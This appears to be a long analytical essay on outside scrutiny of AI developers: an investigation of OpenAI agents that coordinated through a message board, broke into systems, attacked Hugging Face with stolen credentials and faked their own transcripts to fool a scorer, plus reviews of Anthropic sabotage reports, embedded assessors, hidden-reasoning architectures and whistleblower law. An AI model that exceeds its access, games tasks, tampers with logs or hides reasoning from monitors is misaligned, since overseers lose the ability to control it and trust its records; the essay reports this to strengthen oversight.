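Those dates make sense for a history of the break-in, but they exclude most of what led up to it. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the same service since May. Nearly all the transcripts the team read date from 7 July or later, and only one predates 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the service. OpenAI told the team that the replacement had erased the agents' earlier messages and that the team had missed no critical step. But OpenAI writes in its technical report that it preserved the old service's storage, so a copy of those messages may still exist.

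### Warnings that didn't reach OpenAI's leaders

The decision to exclude OpenAI's own response mattered because, by the company's account, warnings reached some staff and not others. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

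Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service offline. Responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in, fixed the vulnerability and rebuilt the service. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes that, at that point, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand why agents' communication mattered. The agents set up a new board the next day.

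This is the clearest known case of safety information not being passed on inside an AI developer before a serious incident. OpenAI doesn't blame an access rule, so the case is not clear evidence against information barriers. The staff who saw the board may have been free to tell anyone but not have thought it important, which would be closer to the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. The outside team had no mandate to ask who knew about the board, whom they told or whether any rule had discouraged them from sharing it.

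### How the record grew between visits

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the team about 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. The team asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries. Most of these entries were fragments of files, and the full set made up more than 70,000 messages and files. In its first draft, the team warned that it couldn't draw confident conclusions.

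On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but offered to continue without it if their report could state the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying that assembling the data would take much longer. It also invited them back to ask how it had put together the data they already had.

During the second visit, Wijk and colleagues estimated how much was missing from the transcripts by picking random messages from the board and searching for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

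OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it ran a simpler, broader search for any agent that had interacted with the main board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The team now had about 1,300, including the earlier ones. They traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in this set. Because some transcripts had gaps or ended early, they estimated they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

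The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. A reviewer who receives only transcripts can't make this check, but a developer could make it possible in an ordinary safety review by providing a second record, such as a list of all the runs in a project, even if it withheld the contents of some runs.

After the second visit, the team was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. The extra data let them work out who had written and read each important message, and the order of the agents' projects. They also discovered that agents had tampered with some of the transcripts. If the inquiry had ended after the two days OpenAI first planned, the public would probably have learned none of this from outside investigators.

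### Transcripts that the agents had changed

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they were looking for ways to fool it. Every successful fake the team found was a small, obvious test. The team couldn't rule out subtler fakes, but would have expected to see some moderately ambitious attempts if agents had managed anything much worse.

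OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. But the outside team found faked results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, which the team describes as the real record, not a copy that agents could edit. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log, though neither side explains the discrepancy. The outside team had not seen OpenAI's report before both were published on 26 August, and checking it was outside the team's scope. The discrepancy should be resolved, because a monitor that reads a faked transcript may miss what the agent did.

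The cut-off date also made it harder to judge whether the message board was intact. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it. The team had no transcripts from the week after 13 July, when tampering would have been easiest. They thought it unlikely that agents had made important changes, because the agents had little reason to and the attempts the team saw had failed.

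Even the records the team had were too long to read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The team therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Between the first and last visits, OpenAI increased tenfold the amount of text the team could process per minute, and the model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. Some of it was wrong. In one case the model overlooked a large amount of data, and in another it invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

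The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second copy of the model to check the write-up, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. With more time and people, they would have depended less on the model, though no team could have read everything by hand.

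### The model that nobody could run

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The team could query Sol but not the research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

According to the technical report, this decision was among OpenAI's first containment measures. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the known work using this family of models and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It then moved the saved versions to restricted storage, deleted the copies that researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys.

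OpenAI gives no separate reason for keeping its own researchers out. The most likely reason is containment, since the model had just helped break into another company and OpenAI was still repairing the systems that had failed to contain it. Some critics suspect that OpenAI also wanted to protect its research secrets. It did remove details of the model's training from the outsiders' report, citing intellectual property, but that doesn't establish why it closed the model. If OpenAI had only wanted to keep secrets from outsiders, it could have left the model open to its own staff.

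Without the model, the team could study what the agents had done but couldn't run experiments to find out why. For example, it couldn't test whether impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, although the evidence strongly suggests they did. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. With access to the model, the team could have given it only solvable tasks, or put it in front of a message board without an impossible task, to see whether it still joined in. The team could also have checked whether the model would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances.

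OpenAI has published one experiment of this kind. After the attack, it built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems outside its task, and found that the instructions and software used in its commercial products could reduce this behaviour more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested, so the result may not apply to the research model, which it had trained to be unusually persistent.

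The closure has a good safety argument behind it, since someone who can run a dangerous model can also lose control of it again. But it is also an information barrier. OpenAI's engineers have to design repairs for the behaviour of a model that the company's researchers can no longer test, so they depend on its old transcripts, just as the outsiders did. OpenAI says it may switch affected models back on for particular kinds of work, under tighter controls.

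### Thirty excerpts and a statement about redactions

OpenAI agreed in advance that the team could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and in response the team made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

The private version the team gave OpenAI quoted the agents' chains of thought more than 100 times. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty raw excerpts in the public version. The team paraphrased others, putting each paraphrase in curly brackets and any part they weren't sure they understood in angle brackets.

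But the limit kept some evidence from readers. At one point an agent appeared to doubt whether a method of faking its transcript would fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues hadn't chosen that passage as one of their thirty, and they didn't understand it well enough to paraphrase it, so they left it out. With the original words, other researchers could have tried to work out what the agent meant. A second reader is most useful for unclear passages like this one, which were also the easiest to lose under this rule.

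Some transcripts lost material when an agent's computing environment reset itself. The team calculated the loss at 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board, but believes the real figure is about 3% or 4%. OpenAI also redacted the team's reasons for this correction, so readers can't judge it for themselves, although the difference is small and the team's other check supports the lower figure.

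A redaction summary statement at the top of the report says that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". It is meant to tell readers whether OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe. This gives readers some protection against unmarked removals, because if OpenAI had insisted on hiding an important finding without a note, the team would have had to change the statement or knowingly publish a false one.

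But the guarantee covers only the team's conclusions, which answer only the seven agreed questions. A detail about the research model's training could be essential to explaining how the behaviour began, even if it is irrelevant to the order of events in July. The statement also covers only what OpenAI cut from the report, not records it never supplied. For those, readers have to check the team's list of limitations.

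### What METR had said it would need

On 28 July, the day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms, METR published its view of what a proper investigation should involve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR thought investigators should have.

| What METR wanted | What the team received |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
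| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct what happened | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| For a deeper inquiry, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Nothing |

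The outside team had fairly good access to records of the attack but poor access to anything that could explain its cause. OpenAI searched the training records itself and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also rose sharply. In some cases the agents had earned rewards for this behaviour, which would have taught them to repeat it. These may be the most important findings about why the attack happened, but they come from the company that ran the training, and the outside team couldn't check them.

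METR said in July that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August inquiry was the narrower kind, carried out by three people in six days. It would be unfair to criticise them for not completing a full investigation in that time, but it would be a mistake for OpenAI or anyone else to treat their report as an investigation of the cause.

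### Whether the inquiry was independent

Some critics think this inquiry shouldn't be called "independent". OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the records and could delete text. It also decides whether METR and Redwood may come back after the next incident, which gives them a reason to avoid offending it. The critics would prefer something like a US air accident inquiry, where investigators have legal powers and don't need the airline's permission. They mostly blame OpenAI for setting the terms, not the team for accepting them.

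METR's best answer is a footnote that was in the report from the start. In it, Wijk and colleagues say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they admit that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims and argue that OpenAI was forthcoming and set a strong precedent by letting them in while its own investigation was under way.

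The admission is to their credit, but they don't say which judgement calls they mean. Readers should probably discount the report's praise for OpenAI and assume that some criticism is milder than it might have been. They have less reason to doubt the main findings. The team concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as trying to steal the answers. The team also published the evidence of faked transcripts, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance about its logs. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but it left both findings in.

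OpenAI's control over the questions was a more serious limit than its control over the text. The team could list the questions they hadn't investigated, but they couldn't make OpenAI answer them. METR could have refused the terms, but the public would then have had only OpenAI's account. An embedded assessor with lasting access to the company's systems would have less need to negotiate for each set of transcripts, but would still need the company's permission to be there.

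## What outside assessors are allowed to read and publish

OpenAI let investigators in after the Hugging Face attack. Developers also give outside assessors access when there has been no incident, either by sending them documents or by having them work inside the company. These assessors can often read far more than they may publish, and everyone else has to judge the models from what is published.

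### The evidence behind Anthropic's first sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), released in October 2025, describes the risk of sabotage from the company's models as very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Two reviews accompanied the report, one by Anthropic's own staff and one by METR.

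METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic shared with METR from 20 August onwards. A small METR team received redacted and unredacted versions of the risk report, an unredacted draft of the internal review, and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. It also saw the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 fell below one of the company's danger thresholds. At first the team couldn't discuss this material with the rest of METR.

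METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions its judgement would depend on. One was that nobody had seen the model sandbag at any point in training. Anthropic answered every item, but METR couldn't publish the answers. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact staff privately. By publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose account wasn't substantially inconsistent with the company's. That is a very small sample, but the method is good and would be easy to repeat with more people.

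In one of its answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead. The people answering for the company apparently didn't have the models' full training history.

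Anthropic's redactions covered how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and where its internal research stood. The company marked each redaction in the text, and METR confirmed this publicly. METR also agreed that the removed details could help competitors or people planning misuse. It asked for one change, where Anthropic had cut its reasons for believing that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR's own conclusion relied on those reasons, so Anthropic added a description of the evidence it had shared. That evidence included an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4. METR couldn't verify the estimate directly and had to trust Anthropic, so readers are relying on METR's judgment that Anthropic could be trusted on this point.

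METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that it would notice a model hiding its motives. Anthropic argued that a model could hardly work out how to hide its motives without writing down some of the plan. METR replied that concealment might be "instinctual", a habit learned through reward that needs no written plan. It also urged Anthropic to document incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers, to make its claims of a clean record more convincing.

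Anthropic had the right to check METR's review for confidential information before it was published, and made no changes. METR had already influenced the report by then. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

### A section that didn't support its conclusion

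METR changed its method when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. METR (2026) published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of a revised version it received on 3 March, which Anthropic had not yet released. Publishing both lets readers see the objections METR had before Anthropic responded. METR promised a further review if the text Anthropic released differed from the revised version in ways that affected METR's opinion.

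METR's most critical verdict came in May, on the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI that automates research and development. The section argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating this work was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of Opus 4.6, but the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the survey was poorly framed. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully.

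METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the low estimate because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR's updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covers Anthropic's planned changes and repeats the finding of inadequate support.

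So a developer can judge a model correctly using reasoning that would have failed to identify a more dangerous one. The episode is also fairly good evidence that METR's document reviews aren't a formality, because METR published an unfavourable verdict on a company whose cooperation it needs.

METR's *Updates* (2026) lists two later reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report, one dated 20 October on the section about misalignment in high-stakes settings and one dated 5 November on the section about automated research. That report had a larger omission than the 2025 one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had a Claude model review its assessment and published the criticisms. One was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have printed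 an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A Claude model is an unusual choice of reviewer for a report on Claude models, but its criticism ran against the company's interest. When a company removes a whole incident, an outside reader who has seen the original can at least tell the public whether the missing material changes the conclusion.

### Four companies and the option to leave quietly

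METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and described how it used and monitored AI internally.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that text, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

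Any company could withdraw without explanation until it had approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR disclosed all this and acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers had influenced the design.

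If a developer can leave the exercise without public notice, readers can't tell whether four developers joined, or five joined and one left after reading its private report. If the developers with the worst results are the most likely to leave, the remaining results will make the industry look safer than it is. There is no sign that any developer did leave, and some might never have joined without the option. Allowing silent exits is a reasonable concession for a first attempt, but it would be a bad feature of a permanent system. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

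### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor can come across things that a document reviewer would usually miss because the developer didn't think to send them. METR (2026) described in a progress report how one of its employees spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, with access to internal systems, testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. According to 4o4-ai, a website that summarised METR's announcement, Anthropic received the employee's full 26-page report, while only some METR staff received a copy, with redactions. If so, most of the assessor's colleagues couldn't check the work.

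OpenAI tried a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research sent one researcher each. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their computers never left the building. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. During the same weeks, the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack negotiated the right to tell readers about important redactions. Both groups worked for the same two organisations at the same company, so the difference probably reflects what each negotiated more than any fixed security need.

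Anthropic announced a more lasting arrangement on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic will instead let outsiders study the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, describes three tiers of access. Six METR employees have the top tier, which gives them company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

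Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing inspectors permanently in large banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can choose its assessors and ask them to leave.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and names four assessors. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, had worked with the company before. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire develops tools for analysing what happens inside them. OpenAI says it gives the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

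Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of each organization's pilot. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes further details from Apollo and OpenAI in his newsletter, thezvi. A dash in the table marks a term that none of these sources gives.

| Arrangement | People and duration | Access | Exclusions | Who may redact | May assessors disclose redactions? |
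|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026: METR | One person, three weeks | Internal systems, to test part of the agent monitoring | — | — | — |
| OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August 2026: METR and Redwood | Two people, three weeks | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff | Unaccompanied visits, taking devices off the premises | OpenAI | Not independently |
| Anthropic, October 2026, top tier: METR | Six people | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Customer data, legally privileged information, architecture | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Yes, and may dispute them |
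| Anthropic, October 2026, middle tier | — | More information than the lowest tier | — | Anthropic | Yes, and may dispute them |
| Anthropic, October 2026, lowest tier: SecureBio | — | Material for a narrow investigation | Matters outside that investigation | Anthropic must approve publication | — |
| OpenAI, November 2026: Apollo | Six people, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, monitoring, approved staff | Material withheld for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions |
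| OpenAI, November 2026: METR | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Other training runs, in the first phase | — | — |
| OpenAI, November 2026: Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Further material if OpenAI refuses it; publication of results on internal-only models | OpenAI may request redactions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
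| OpenAI, November 2026: Goodfire | — | Models' internal activity, including during training | — | — | — |

Outside assessors can now say more about redactions than they could in the summer. In July, METR and Redwood couldn't independently tell readers what OpenAI had removed from their summary. Apollo can now explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Transluce will also report which extra records it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, so readers will know about some of the material it never received.

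Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones the public knows least about. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive all of Transluce's findings unredacted, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee directly. This gives the committee evidence about OpenAI's safety tests that doesn't come from the company's managers. OpenAI's earlier directors badly lacked such evidence.

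Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an auditor. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its work may well make the models safer, but it doesn't count as an independent check in the way METR's might.

### Why architecture is off limits

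METR's access is broad, but Anthropic's exclusion of architecture is a significant gap, and accounts differ on how strict it is. The fuller CNA story describes architecture as "off limits", along with customer data and legally privileged information. A shorter CNA version lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. The difference matters because METR can still consider the design in its assessment if it is allowed to read about it and only has to keep it out of print.

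Anthropic has a strong commercial reason for the rule. Its limits on outgoing data can't stop an assessor from remembering an idea for a better architecture and sharing it elsewhere. METR will also be working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has accused its staff of passing on secrets, but The Straits Times reports that developers worry embedded assessors could take them to rivals. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which presumably address the same concern.

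The safety argument for letting assessors see the architecture concerns the chain of thought. A conventional language model produces each token by passing information through a fixed stack of layers. If a line of reasoning needs more sequential steps than there are layers, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Reviewers can read that result too, so the model's written reasoning gives them some view of how it handles hard problems.

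A different model design could make the written reasoning less informative. A hypothetical model with 100 layers can take at most about 100 sequential steps between written tokens. If its designers let it send information through the same layers 50 times before writing the next token, the limit rises to about 5,000. More hidden steps don't mean that a model is plotting, but its written reasoning could then leave out much more of the work. A reviewer who didn't know about the change might trust a clean transcript as much as before.

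METR asked Anthropic about this in 2025. Its list of assumptions included that the model didn't perform "especially high amounts of computation" between observable tokens, and that the model's reasoning didn't take some other variable form METR hadn't seen. It also asked about surprising features, such as a scratchpad shared between many copies of a model. These are partly questions about architecture, and METR could ask them without seeing the design. None of the accounts of the October 2026 agreement indicates that Anthropic has adopted an architecture with more hidden reasoning, or explains whether the company must tell METR if it does.

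A short answer from the company would protect the design and might be enough for many reviews. But there is reason to be careful with such answers, because Anthropic's first answer about chain-of-thought pressure was wrong and had to be corrected. METR could also test the model from outside by giving it hard problems and forbidding it to write out any reasoning. A sudden improvement over earlier models would suggest that the model was doing more of its reasoning without writing it down. This test requires no confidential information, although a model could sandbag it.

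Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to show that it would detect reasoning aimed at subverting its controls, and that a model's reasoning therefore has to stay legible. Without knowing a model's architecture, an assessor can test today's monitors but will find it much harder to judge whether they will still work on a model with a new design.

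### What assessors can publish from staff conversations

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If someone who isn't on the list approaches an assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reproduces an NPR story.

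Under the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish what it learns in a conversation, even an approved one, unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that the team restarted a training run after a model switched off a monitor. Apollo could look for the restart in the records of training interventions, which its agreement covers. If it found the entry, it would have independent proof. If the only trace was a Slack conversation that Apollo couldn't read, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation confirming the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish the refusal but not the account.

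A rule like this helps keep errors out of the public report, since engineers misremember things and someone who saw only part of an event may describe it wrongly. Staff may also speak more freely if they know that a casual remark won't be published as an established fact. Apollo can still use what it hears to decide where to look next.

The drawback is greatest for facts that leave no record. The most important thing an employee tells an assessor might be that nobody ran a particular test, which is difficult to prove from files. The request for an attestation could also expose the source. If only three people knew about the restarted run, OpenAI could guess who had talked, and an employee who thought of this might keep quiet.

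In 2025 METR interviewed an Anthropic employee to check whether the company's formal answers were true. Under the OpenAI rule, the company instead confirms what its employees say, which makes it harder for an assessor to publicly correct a mistaken official account unless it can find a document that contradicts it.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

On 12 September, after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators with employee-level access, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published later that month, interpreted these commitments as promises of employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment.

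The clearest evidence that OpenAI's first phase falls short is that Transluce, an assessor that accepted its terms, writes that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. METR said in October that independent investigators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

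Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. The lack of Slack access is a serious gap if everything at OpenAI ran on Slack, as French-Owen recalled. The newsletter Thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. It also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed. Balesni had asked colleagues why assessors were still negotiating for small improvements when Altman had already promised them continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

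Mother Jones goes further, arguing that in an independent investigation OpenAI wouldn't decide so much of what the assessors may examine or set different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the published agreements support the facts behind its criticism.

OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standard yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce's agreement gives that expectation some support, because both sides intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurances about frontier models, told NPR that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. According to Head Topics, the company added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI also links the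 programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several developers signed in September and that includes independent assessment of their safety controls. The programme may well satisfy the accord, but Altman made a stronger promise than the accord requires.

OpenAI could defend itself better than it has by pointing out that its own employees don't see everything either. Under information tenting, most of them would have no access to a restricted project's training records, so Apollo's six researchers may be able to read material that thousands of OpenAI staff can't. "Employee-level" access is therefore a vague description unless the developer specifies which employees it means. Anthropic did specify, by comparing METR's access with that of its own risk assessment teams.

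But even an employee with few permissions can usually message a colleague without the company's approval. They can also follow a problem into areas nobody planned to examine, at least until they reach a restricted project, and they don't have to finish in six weeks. OpenAI's assessors must keep to an agreed scope or ask to expand it. By that comparison, the first phase doesn't meet Altman's pledge, although it could lead to something that does. A follow-on agreement that gave assessors access to Slack and dropped the list of approved staff would be a good sign.

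In September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later, it signed an agreement with OpenAI, accepting less access in exchange for the right to explain publicly what it couldn't see. Its reports on OpenAI will be worth reading for those explanations as well as for the findings.

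## How staff can raise a concern, and what has happened to those who did

An outside assessor can ask a developer for records, but the first person to suspect a danger is often an employee. Suppose an engineer notices that jobs from a restricted project never appear in the company's monitoring queue. Perhaps nobody is monitoring the project's model, or the monitoring runs on a system the engineer can't see. The engineer isn't authorized to open the project file that would settle the question. They could be fired for opening it, and reporting the suspicion without it could look careless.

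### How much a person has to know

Whistleblower laws seldom require proof and usually protect a person who has a "reasonable belief" or "reasonable cause to believe" that something is wrong. In practice, the person must sincerely believe it, and someone with the same training and information must be able to reach the same view. Company policies often use a similar test. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which collects developers' survey answers, four companies said their policies protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if they are not certain.

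This test suits people with partial knowledge fairly well because it depends on what they knew at the time, not on what the restricted file turns out to contain. The engineer's report could still have been reasonable even if the project did have its own monitoring. It would be harder to defend if the engineer had ignored the project leader's explanation of where the monitoring ran.

An information barrier causes more trouble under laws that also require the danger to be "specific and substantial". The engineer can describe the missing jobs precisely but may not know what the model can do, and so may be unable to show that leaving it unmonitored would be dangerous. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect that a proposed federal law with similar wording would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. An employee who lacks access to information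 about the model may only be able to speculate.

### Who may hear a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court filings made under seal. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or to outside assessors such as METR, so an employee needs the company's permission to show an assessor a trade secret.

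The immunity has other gaps. It covers liability under trade-secret law but doesn't stop an employer from dismissing someone, which is covered by whistleblower laws. It applies only to suspected violations of the law, and some of the dangers that worry AI researchers may be legal. It also doesn't excuse unlawful access to the material. The engineer could tell an official about the missing jobs and where the relevant file is probably stored, but couldn't count on immunity after breaking into the project's folder to copy it.

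EU law gives people more freedom in how they obtain evidence. Under the Whistleblower Directive, a person who makes a protected report isn't liable for acquiring the information unless acquiring it was itself a crime. The report can include trade secrets if the person reasonably believed that disclosing them was necessary to reveal the breach. An employee might therefore keep their protection after breaking a company rule by reading a file left open to them, but might lose it if they used a colleague's password.

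According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold partly agree, writing that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to a competitor. That risk is a good reason to limit who can receive reports, but a weak reason to object to confidential reports to a regulator. It is harder to decide whether assessors should receive them, because assessors may understand a training log much better than a government lawyer would, but some also work inside rival companies.

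### Reporting inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), employees can take a concern to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, a telephone and web service. OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024 and allows anonymous reports. The company prohibits retaliation and says employees may also report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the California attorney general's office. A more recent version of the policy has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns, which is useful because a model can be dangerous even if no one has done anything wrong.

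Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objects that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. The article is about OpenAI's 2024 policy, which the company has since revised. But the conflict is hard to avoid in any company where lawyers handle the reports, because a lawyer who writes down that a complaint is justified may be creating evidence against their own client.

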